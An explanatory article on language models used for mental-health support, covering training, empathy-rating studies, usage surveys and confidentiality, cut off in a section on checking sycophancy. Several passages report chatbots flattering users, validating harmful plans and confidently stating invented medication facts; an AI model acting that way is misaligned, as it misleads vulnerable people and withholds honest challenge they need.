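# Language Models as Mental-Health Support: Empathy, Disclosure and Confidentiality

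## What psychotherapy asks of a language model that programming and translation do not

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and people use them to write software, translate letters and look things up. Some people also talk to them about loneliness, panic or a failing marriage. Mental-health support is the broad term for any conversation that a person seeks for relief from distress, whether or not it amounts to treatment. Psychotherapy is a narrower term for the treatment of psychological distress through structured conversation with a trained, accountable professional.

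A language model's performance in programming or translation is a poor guide to its fitness for psychotherapy. A person in distress expects empathy and has to disclose things that could do real damage if they got out. A human therapist would have a duty to keep those disclosures confidential, but no chatbot can be held to that duty.

### How a language model is built

Developers start with an enormous amount of text from books, websites, posts and comments, and split it into tokens. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes tokens as word fragments, much like syllables. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "I can't do this any", a trained English model gives "more" a high probability and "cheese" almost none. If the model gave probability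 *p* to the token that actually comes next in the text, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears 0. The training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error, and repeats this over all the text.

A model at this stage can continue a document but won't reliably answer a question. So developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions followed by good answers. Then people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict those marks. Further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that score well, which can also teach it to please people. For code, developers can replace the human rater with an automatic check that the program runs and returns the right result, but no equivalent exists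 for a reply to someone who is grieving.

### What a client gets from a therapist

Sympathetic listening is only about half of therapy. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) describes a practice of clarification, explanation and "productive disruption". The clinician gently challenges a distorted thought, asks the client to tolerate the discomfort that follows, and helps to replace the thought with a sounder one. Few people will put up with that from someone they don't trust, which is why therapists give weight to the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. A client who likes her therapist but thinks they are working on the wrong problem has a weak alliance.

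Much of the therapeutic alliance depends on empathy, which can be cognitive, affective or motivational. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is feeling some of it oneself. Motivational empathy is caring enough to devote effort and attention to the person. In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) accept that language models can simulate cognitive empathy to a considerable extent, but deny that they have the other two kinds. Part of their argument is that a therapist has limited time and energy, so the client knows that the therapist gives something up to attend to them for an hour. A program that can attend to a million people at once gives up nothing by attending to one more.

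Yirmiya and Fonagy also propose a reason this should affect the outcome. Their central idea is epistemic trust, a willingness to take in what another person says because that person seems authentic and reliable. People with bad early experiences are often too guarded about what others tell them. A client who feels understood becomes less guarded and able to learn from the therapist. She starts to think more flexibly about her own mind and other people's, and carries the habit into relationships outside therapy. The theory is attractive, but the direct evidence they cite for it consists of preliminary analyses of psychodynamic therapy sessions.

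The client also needs to know who else could learn what she says. This depends on privacy, confidentiality and privilege, which people often confuse. Privacy is a person's control over who learns what about them. Confidentiality is a professional's duty not to reveal what a client has said, except in defined cases. Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain communications out of court. A diary in a locked drawer is private, but nobody owes its writer confidentiality, and a court may well be able to demand the diary.

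### Five points of comparison

| | Programming | Translation | Psychotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the output | Automatic tests, and any programmer who reads the code | Anyone who reads both languages | Another therapist, in part; the client, slowly |
| How soon an error shows | Often in seconds, when the program runs | When a bilingual reader sees it | After weeks or months, sometimes never |
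| What the user must reveal | The code and the fault | The text, which may concern someone else | Thoughts, history and often other people's secrets |
| Whether the relationship is part of the result | No | No | Yes, on most accounts of therapy |
| Who answers for a breach | The supplier, to the code's owner, under contract | The translator or agency, usually under contract | The therapist, personally, under a professional duty |

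A single sentence, "I can't do this any more", shows how much the task changes from column to column.

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "I can't do this anymore" into French. "Je n'en peux plus" means that the speaker is at the end of their strength, while "je ne peux plus faire ça" is closer to saying that the thing has become impossible or unbearable. The surrounding lines usually show which one fits, and a French reader can quickly see whether the model chose correctly. The request reveals almost nothing about the user, since the speaker may be a character in a novel.

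Now put the sentence in an issue tracker, the list on which users of a program report its faults, under a button that exports a report. The likely meaning is that the last update broke the button. A coding assistant finds the change that did it, repairs the function and runs the tests, and the user clicks the button to see whether the file arrives. How the user felt about the matter has no bearing on whether the repair works. (If the writer is an exhausted volunteer who maintains the program and is about to quit, the sentence has stopped being a software comment, and the tests will all pass anyway.)

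A client who tells a therapist "I can't do this any more" could mean her job, her marriage, the care of a sick parent, the therapy or her life. Shah and colleagues give a similar statement, "I don't want to go on anymore", as an example of a client disclosing suicidal thoughts, which clinicians learn to treat as a red flag. "I can't do this any more" is vaguer, so the therapist will probably ask what "this" is, and can also draw on last week's session and the client's face and voice. A therapist who guesses wrong could offer comfort about a bad week at work and miss a plan for suicide, or give a crisis hotline number and silence someone who wanted to talk about her manager. Neither mistake produces an error message, as a mistake in code might, and the client may thank the therapist and go home.

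A therapy client also decides what to say next based on how the therapist responded to what came before, whereas a translator's choices don't change the source text.

### Which differences are of kind

Marc Augustin, a psychotherapist, described much of this contrast in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, in an essay published by Project Syndicate (2023) and by the Oman Observer as *Can AI replace human therapists?* (2023). He argued that therapy is harder to automate than one might expect, given that language is its main tool and a system can digest thousands of pages of manuals and case studies. He drew on a distinction in psychotherapy research between specific and common factors. Specific factors are the techniques a therapist deliberately uses, such as gradual exposure to spiders for someone who fears them. Common factors are empathy, hope, trust, and agreement on expectations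 and goals, which are present in all successful therapy. Augustin argued that therapy needs both, because a cold expert with the right technique will fail, as will a kind therapist who works on problems irrelevant to the patient.

He also objected that what a patient says in therapy is confidential, whereas a language model might reuse it to improve its output. He thought it "far-fetched" that people would be comfortable giving such a system their intrusive thoughts and obsessions. He thought anonymising the data would not resolve this concern, since patients would still be handing health information to private companies on a large scale.

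The essay assumes part of its conclusion. It lists empathy among "genuinely human traits", so concluding that software can't supply it takes little further argument. The contrast between therapy and other language work is also less sharp than it looks, because the essay compares therapy with easy cases, such as a public web page or a phrase on a menu, and both programming and translation include harder ones.

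Programming can come close to therapy in what the user must reveal. A company's unreleased source code may be worth more than any individual's secrets, and developers can easily paste passwords into a chatbot along with the faulty lines. The difference is one of degree, though a large one, because the damage is easier to repair in programming. A company can cancel a leaked password the same afternoon, but nobody can undo the disclosure of an affair or a diagnosis.

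An interpreted medical interview is closer still to therapy. The interpreter hears everything the doctor hears. Neither the doctor nor the patient can check the translation, since each speaks only one of the languages, and an error may be discovered only after it has led to the wrong treatment. Legal advice shares most of therapy's remaining features. A client has to tell the lawyer embarrassing facts, the lawyer owes confidentiality, privilege protects much of their communication, and a badly drafted will may go unnoticed until the client has died. These kinds of work therefore differ by degree in how easily errors can be checked, how long they take to surface, how much the person must disclose and how accountable the practitioner is. Therapy is near one end of this range, but so are many other kinds of work. A duty of confidentiality is lost whenever a model replaces a professional who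 owed one, whether a lawyer or a therapist.

The relationship is the better candidate for a difference in kind between therapy and other work. Patients prefer a kind interpreter, and clients tell more to a lawyer they trust, but a rude interpreter can still translate correctly and a cold lawyer can still draw up a valid will. In therapy, if Augustin and Yirmiya and Fonagy are right, a client's sense that another person understands her helps cure her, so the result can't be delivered without the relationship.

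That condition may not hold, because some evidence points the other way. Grohol reports a randomised trial in which young adults assigned to Woebot, a mental health chatbot, had significantly fewer depressive symptoms after two weeks than a comparison group that received only information. He also cites a review that pooled several chatbot studies and found small to moderate improvements in users' depression and anxiety scores. Many such chatbots use exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test and replace unhelpful thoughts, and Grohol thinks conversational prompts can deliver these exercises without a human therapist. If so, specific factors can produce a fair amount of benefit on their own. The trials don't settle this, because many had weak comparison groups or none, and follow-up was short. A trial against an information sheet also can't separate the effect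 of the exercises from that of any attachment people formed to the program. For now, the relationship seems necessary for some of therapy's benefits and unnecessary for some others, but it isn't known which are which.

### Three arrangements

The model's share of these demands depends on who else is involved. The most common arrangement is a general-purpose chatbot that some people turn to for support. A therapy product is a chatbot that a company offers for mental-health support or treatment. A clinician's tool is a model that a licensed professional uses while remaining responsible for the client.

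*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies published between 2020 and May 2024. Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly built specialised models with explicit mechanisms for recognising emotions and producing empathetic answers. Afterwards, they increasingly adapted general-purpose models, which made conversation more flexible but raised new worries about safety and reliability. Many products in use still rely on fixed rules or older models because their makers can predict what these will do.

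People who turn to a general-purpose chatbot for mental-health support usually bring a need that its maker did not design for. Grohol complains that such a chatbot lacks the defined scope, documented safety protocols and clinical oversight that therapy products generally have, and that it can state invented facts about medication as confidently as true ones. But a product's label does not guarantee these safeguards. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, gives Woebot and Replika as examples of apps marketed for mental-health support, but they are different kinds of product, and Replika is best known as an artificial companion.

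The clinician's tool is the least visible of the three and changes the problem most. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that some counselling conversations involved drafting clinical documentation and assessment materials, which suggests that therapists were among the users. Augustin had proposed a similar tool that would offer a therapist a list of personalised interventions for a complex case. With such tools, a trained person can reject a bad suggestion before it reaches the client, and a licensed clinician is responsible for the outcome. The relationship stays between two people. Disclosure remains a problem, because the client's history may still go to a technology company, even if the client typed none of it.

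### How many people seek such support

Surveys show far more use of chatbots for therapy than usage logs do, and people on both sides of the argument about chatbot therapy quote whichever figures suit them.

The best source on US adults is the Pew Research Center, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so this is roughly a fifth of chatbot users. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

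Teenagers and students use chatbots this way at about the same rate. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from November 2025. In it, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental-health professional. Augustin doubted that people would confide in such a system, which was wrong at least as a prediction of behaviour. Of those who had sought this advice, 92% called it somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers caution that the chatbots' flattery may partly explain this.

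Ueda and colleagues found a much higher rate. In their October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, about 35% said they used such tools for mental-health support at least once in a typical week. Several features of the survey raise the figure. The respondents came from a commercial online panel and were not nationally representative, the invitation described a study of mental-health help-seeking, and 70% had seen a mental-health professional at some point. The questionnaire also counted ordinary personal difficulties as mental-health concerns. The survey is more useful for comparisons within the sample than for estimating national use.

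A still larger figure, 48.7%, is widely cited. Grohol applies it to people with mental-health concerns in general. Shah and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original survey, say it covers only participants who had a mental-health diagnosis and already used language models. We can infer little from it about people with a diagnosis who don't use them.

People turn to chatbots for mental-health support partly because alternatives are scarce. In a national study that Grohol cites, only 18.5% of US psychiatrists could see new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. Enthusiasm seems to play a smaller part. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 36% said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, 17%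 said that they do more to help, and 33% weren't sure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots most for support, were more likely than average to say that they do more to hurt (41%), but also more likely to say that they do more to help (23%).

Usage logs suggest that emotional support is a small share of what people use chatbots for. Anthropic's 2025 study began with about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning personal exchanges that people began out of emotional or psychological need, including requests for relationship advice and coaching. Shah and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.34% from the same study for psychotherapy and counselling. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a higher share, roughly 6% in a sample from March and April 2026, but it counted anyone asking what they should do in their own lives, and a quarter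 of those questions concerned careers. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and lists the idea of AI as therapist and companion as a myth.

People do use language models for emotional support, and the survey and log figures are compatible because surveys count people, while logs count conversations or messages. Suppose 100 users each hold 50 conversations in a month, and ten of them each spend ten of those conversations on their distress. In a survey, 10% of users would report seeking support, but only 2% of the logged conversations would be about distress. Even a small share can amount to many messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is more than 47 million.

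The log figures, too, depend heavily on what the analyst decides to count. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a study by McBain and colleagues of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The study found that 0.21% involved an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.90% were classified as having any mental-health content. The higher figure is unreliable because the automatic classifier, when checked against human coders, wrongly flagged about one in twenty irrelevant conversations, and that error rate alone could produce a figure near 5%. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) notes that the collection is also unusual in leaning towards casual and creative use. A short story about a depressed detective, for example, would count under the looser definition.

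An average across all users obscures those who matter most for safety. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* found that emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare overall and that, even among heavy users, only a small group showed a high degree of it. Ueda and colleagues suggest who might be in such a group. They classed 5.5% of their respondents as heavy users, meaning they turned to AI about their mental health daily, or on several days a week for long stretches. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for age, income, symptoms and other characteristics. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether despair led people to use chatbots or chatbot use made their despair worse. Either way, someone who types "I can't do this any more" late at night is more likely than the average user to mean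 that they are considering suicide.

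## How to measure empathy in a model's replies

No automatic check can tell whether a reply is empathic, so researchers ask people. They collect human and model replies to someone's account of a problem, and readers score each one for how empathic it seems. The score measures perceived empathy, which is how far a reader or recipient judges a reply to show understanding and care, whatever produced it. Chatbots usually score higher than the doctors, nurses and other professionals they are compared with. How much this result matters to someone judging a chatbot for mental-health support depends on how the researchers set up the test.

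### Choices in designing a test

The choice of rater probably matters most. An outsider can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but often can't know whether it is right about the person. Suppose a woman writes "I can't do this any more" about her marriage and gets a warm paragraph about burnout at work. An outsider who has seen only her sentence may well give the reply the top score. Clinicians know more about what a helpful reply does, but they are outsiders too. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) note in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* that professionals' ratings of empathy have differed from those of the people receiving care.

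Recipients can notice a wrong guess in a reply, but the way the reply is presented also sways them. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people bring their own problems to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For five seconds before the advice appeared, some of them saw a "thinking" note that presented empathy and validation as the chatbot's goals. The researchers generated the advice with the same instructions for everyone. People who saw the note rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among people who saw no note.

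Researchers also choose how long the exchange lasts. A single reply is easy to collect and score, but it can't show whether a supporter changes approach as the person reveals more, which is much of what happens in an hour of therapy. Another choice is whether to tell raters who wrote each reply. Hiding the author isolates the effect of the words, while naming the author is closer to ordinary use, since people who open a chatbot generally know what they are talking to. Researchers must also choose which humans to compare the model with. Volunteers who answer strangers on a forum are easy to recruit and perhaps easy to outperform. A therapist who has known the client for a year would be a much better comparison, but almost no studies have included one.

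The wording of the question also makes a difference. In Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Davis says empathy is "too easy" to define, because everyone has a definition and nobody agrees. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues collected, some raters scored "bedside manner", others scored compassion, and others judged whether the reply was "empathetic or friendly", though a reply can be friendly without showing any understanding.

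### What readers prefer when they don't know the author

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals on questions from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. The other two were in dermatology. The reviewers could combine the figures from 13 studies, including one of the dermatology studies, and found that chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher than health professionals (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

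Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, came to the same conclusion from a wider psychological literature. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, they reviewed 23 studies, most of which used short written descriptions of someone in need of support. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, give the review's combined estimate as a Hedges' *g* of 0.54, based on 19 effect sizes that all favoured the AI.

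Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two averages in units of how much individual scores vary:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>model</sub> − *M*<sub>human</sub>) / *s*

The two *M*s are the average ratings, *s* is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and *J* is a correction that stops small samples from exaggerating the gap. *J* is about 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of ratings. With 20 ratings it shrinks the result by about 4%, and with 200 by less than half a percent. Dividing by *s* lets researchers combine a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a ten-point scale. In an experiment by Gueorguieva and colleagues, raters gave GPT-4 Turbo's replies 4.18 out of 5 on average and human replies 3.71, a gap of 0.47 points, or 0.39 standard deviations.

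*g* can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human reply. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, that probability is Φ(*g*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The √2 is needed because the difference between two random scores varies more than either score does. For *g* = 0.54 this is Φ(0.38), or about 0.65, so the model's reply scores higher in about 65 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The same conversion turns a lead of 0.87 into 73 of 100, the figure Howcroft and colleagues give. These figures are approximations, because real ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties. They describe pairs of replies, so they don't mean that 65% of people prefer the chatbot.

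The averages combine very different results. In Howcroft and colleagues' review, 97% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. The chatbots' lead in empathy ranged from 2.08 standard deviations over officers who answer patients' complaints to −0.99 against dermatologists, who beat ChatGPT. Only one of the 15 studies compared a chatbot with licensed mental-health professionals. GPT-4 led by 0.97 in that study, but the questions came from Reddit and the raters were a psychology undergraduate and an intern. Only one study used a validated questionnaire, and its lead of 0.15 was based on four patient emails.

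The human replies were often a weak benchmark. In the best-known study, the doctors were volunteers answering questions on a Reddit forum, and clinicians rated only 4.6% of their answers as empathic, against 45.1% of ChatGPT's. Professionals wrote to their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 15 studies. ChatGPT led by 0.48 in one and trailed by 0.99 in the other, so the evidence from established relationships is limited and mixed. Other reviews agree that chatbots do well, but they add little support. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* finds chatbots generally at least as empathic as physicians, but its eight studies include the same Reddit study and at least one other from Howcroft and colleagues' set.

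Some researchers have compared chatbots with stronger human writers. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked ten people to write compassionate replies to ten short personal stories and kept the five best writers. Later they recruited volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Raters still found GPT-4's replies more compassionate and preferred them. This is better evidence, although the volunteers had trained to support people by telephone, not in writing. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired 27 people with psychology degrees, paid them by the hour and asked for the best empathic response they could give. The three models scored 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations higher than these writers, so time and training may narrow the gap, but they don't close it.

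Longer replies could account for some of the models' lead, since they appear to have taken more effort. In one study in Howcroft and colleagues' review, ChatGPT's full-length answers to surgical patients scored higher than professionals' answers, but its brief answers did not. Length can't explain the whole lead, though, because the psychology graduates wrote 234 words on average, as many as GPT-4 Turbo and considerably more than the other two models, and still scored lower.

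Nearly all these studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or models of similar age, which newer ones have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The weaknesses of the method would affect tests of newer models just as much.

### What changes when people know the author

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants to test how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their response to it. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* quotes the procedure for one of them. Each participant described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a response. All the replies came from an AI instructed to include all three aspects of empathy, so only the belief about the author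 differed. People who believed that a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic, but they rated it lower the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit it.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers also rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled as coming from a human rather than an AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with AI did no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone. If that holds in therapy, therapists who tell clients that they draft messages with a model could seem less caring, even if they check every word.

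A blind test measures what a model gains from its words, and a labelling experiment measures what it loses when people know the source. For a chatbot that discloses that it is a chatbot, the figure most relevant to users is the gain minus the loss.

Researchers disagree about how much of their advantage AI replies lose when people know the source. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), participants described a complex situation in their own lives and got a reply from a human or an AI, with a true or false label of its source. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that the AI's replies made people feel more heard, but that AI and human replies did about equally well when accurately labeled. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' own experiments, the AI kept its lead even when every reply was accurately labeled. One possible reason is that their raters judged replies to somebody else's story,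 whereas Yin and colleagues' participants read replies about their own troubles. Knowing that a reply came from an AI may matter more when the troubles are your own, though two sets of experiments can't establish that.

People's choices differ from their ratings. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) showed participants two decks of cards, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and chose which deck to receive a response from. Over four studies, the last of which used participants' own experiences, they chose the human deck more often but rated the AI's responses as higher in quality and better at making them feel heard. One weakness is that participants rated only the responses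 they had chosen to receive, so the AI's ratings came disproportionately from people who favoured it, or from moments when they did.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, found a similar conflict in a setting closer to therapy. They took 90 questions from a public website where licensed therapists answer questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists who rated the answers did not know that some came from a model. The users rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful. The therapists mostly did too, but there were so few of them that many of the differences in their ratings would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

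For mental-health questions, 76% of the users preferred a human therapist, 16% had no preference, 9% moderately preferred a model and none strongly preferred one. But more than 40% thought they were likely to use a model for such questions, so some of those who preferred a therapist still expected to use a model. The therapists were much more reluctant. About a quarter would recommend a model for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice clients get in a session.

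These answers can fit with the ratings if people want more from a therapist than well-written replies. They may want someone who is responsible for the outcome, or who will remember them next week. Wang and colleagues' survey can't separate these wishes from a general distrust of machines. It also compared models with therapists posting on a public message board, who had never met the person asking.

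### The pattern behind the replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for an explanation of the high scores in the text itself. They began by defining ten "tactics", things a writer can do for someone in distress, and chose ones that a reader could point to in a sentence. A supporter answering "I can't do this any more" could use any of them:

| Tactic | Code | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
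| Paraphrasing | P | "It sounds as if you have reached your limit." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would feel worn out." |
| Empowerment | E | "You have got through harder things than this." |
| Advice | A | "Try taking one evening off this week." |
| Information | I | "Exhaustion makes most problems look bigger." |
| Reappraisal | R | "Needing a rest doesn't mean you have failed." |
| Self-disclosure | | "I felt the same when my father was ill." |
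| Assistance | | "I can sit with him on Saturday." |
| Questioning | | "What is it that you can't do any more?" |

Three people then marked up replies to 101 Reddit posts phrase by phrase, counting consecutive pieces of advice as one instance. Each reply became a string of letters. The first six examples in the table, in order, give XPVEAI.

The researchers then searched these strings for a pattern that matched as many of them, and as much of each, as possible. They wrote the patterns as regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text. The opening they found is `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. A question mark makes an item optional, square brackets mean "any of these", and a plus sign means "one or more". So a reply may begin with an expression of sorrow, then paraphrase and validate in some order, perhaps add encouragement, and move on to advice and information, as in XPVEAI. Longer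 versions of the pattern add further rounds of comfort and advice.

The full pattern matched 83% to 90% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 40% of those from the psychology graduates. Gueorguieva and colleagues had fitted the pattern to those same replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts, with newer models and an automatic classifier to code the replies. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies but only 6% of popular human comments on the same posts. Where it matched a model's reply, it accounted for 81% to 92% of the tactics. Sixty-eight percent of the Reddit comments included a personal experience, whereas the models in the first experiment never talked about themselves.

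Thornton (2026) offers an explanation for the popularity of formulaic replies. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* argues that models benefit from a version of the wisdom of the crowd, the tendency of an average of many people's guesses to beat most individual guesses. A model trained on millions of attempts at comfort produces something like their average, without the clumsiness of any one writer, and this will often beat an individual person's reply. On this view, we would expect replies to follow a recognisable template, and a high rating is not a sign of superhuman understanding.

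The models rarely asked questions. In the first experiment, questions appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's. In therapy this is a serious omission, because the right response depends on the client's answer. The XPVEAI reply to "I can't do this any more" sounds kind, and raters would probably like it, but it offers an evening off without finding out what "this" is. Questions also involve the client in the work. Having to say exactly what is unbearable may help her see it more clearly than hearing that her feelings are valid. Raters comparing single replies have little reason to reward questions, because a question alone looks meagre beside 150 words of comfort and they never see the client's answer.

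The design exaggerates the problem, though. The instructions called for one empathic response of 100 to 150 words to a forum post, and there is little point in asking a question when the conversation ends with that response. For a fairer test, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the ten tactics to real emotional-support conversations, 322 between people and chatbots and 50 between humans. The chatbots asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, and the human supporters in 42%. The gap was much smaller, but the chatbots still gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns.

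Zhan and colleagues also measured repetition, defined as the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for chatbots. Some repetition is inevitable, because a chatbot that gives advice in nearly every turn will repeat it by chance. The researchers therefore also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had not used it. The previous turn made a large difference for chatbots but little for humans. A standard measure of similarity in meaning did not detect this repetition, scoring chatbots at about 0.86 and humans at 0.87, because the subject changes from turn to turn even when the tactics repeat. Users were somewhat less willing to come back after conversations with more repetition (a correlation of −0.29).

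The human and chatbot conversations came from different collections, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the exact figures may not hold for newer systems. Training also seems to reduce the repetition. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models with a reward for changing tactics between turns as well as for empathy. Repetition fell by 26% in the larger model, and empathy scores rose by an average of about 25% across the two models, although another language model did the scoring.

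### Whether empathy requires feeling

Some researchers object to measuring empathy in a model's replies at all, because they think a program can't be empathic however well it scores. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), cite Perry (2023) and Montemayor and colleagues (2022) for this view. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues, much as Yirmiya and Fonagy do, that AI may be capable of cognitive empathy but not the affective or motivational kinds. On this view, a chatbot's "I'm so sorry to hear that" is untrue, however well worded. Perry also stresses the effort that a human willingly makes for a particular person.

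Inzlicht and colleagues ask how expressions of AI empathy affect the people who receive them, and set aside whether the empathy is real. They think it would be good if more people felt heard. In their own informal trials, ChatGPT seemed to lack some human failings, such as tiring of other people's troubles and favouring one's own group. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* goes further and objects to requiring that a machine feel what a patient feels. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so this requirement would hold a machine to a stricter standard than a doctor.

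That is a fair answer about the word "empathy", but it doesn't address responsibility. *Why care resists coding* argues that medical AI lacks both first-person experience and answerability, meaning it has no role in which it must account for what it does to a patient. Either can exist without the other. A therapist who feels nothing during a session still has to answer for her advice, and a machine with feelings might answer to nobody. Someone who cares mainly about answerability can therefore accept every empathy rating in this literature and still oppose replacing therapists with chatbots. The article is less critical of AI that assists a clinician who remains responsible.

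The labelling experiments make it hard to separate the recipient's experience from the question of whether the empathy is real. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users deserve to know when empathy comes from a machine, and call hiding this dishonest and manipulative. But people who know rate the same words lower. By the recipient-centred standard, then, a reply is worse when nobody seems to care behind it, and advocates of empathic AI can't rely on scores from blind tests. Perry and Inzlicht both co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*, which accepts both the advantage of AI-written words and the drop in ratings when they are labelled as AI, so the disagreement is now mostly about what that drop means.

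If people discount AI empathy because they correctly believe the chatbot doesn't care, the discount should last. If they do so mostly because AI is unfamiliar, the discount should fade, and Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that people become more open to advice from AI after good experiences with it. Wenger and colleagues found that participants who knew they were reading an AI's response rated it as more effortful than the human ones. This counts against the idea that recipients discount AI because its attention takes no effort, although the participants may have been judging the care in the writing rather than any sacrifice behind it.

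Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better, and argues that even clear benefits may not be enough to justify using it. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves point out that in therapy, a chatbot's unconditional empathy can support harmful behaviour, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. That person may still feel thoroughly understood and rate the chatbot's empathy very highly.

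## How to check that a warm model still corrects and challenges

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being truthful or giving good advice, and a high empathy score can hide it. It does little harm when someone is planning a project, but in therapy it removes the part of treatment in which the clinician challenges the client. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that this challenge includes complicating one-sided accounts and declining to validate patterns that prolong a client's distress.

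### One belief and three replies

Suppose a client writes: "My sister hasn't answered my message since Tuesday. She's finally worked out that I ruin everything, so I'm going to leave the family alone." The client knows the sister hasn't replied but is guessing why, and the plan to withdraw depends on that guess.

A validating reply might be: "That sounds so painful. You've given them so much, and it makes sense to step back and protect yourself." This reply accepts the guess, invents a history of generosity, and endorses a plan that would leave the client lonelier and less likely to find out that her sister had lost her phone.

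A correcting reply might be: "You have no evidence for that. Your sister is probably busy, and you should ring her." The advice may well be good, but a client who already feels like a burden now feels foolish too and may stop talking. The reply also claims too much, because the sister could really be angry.

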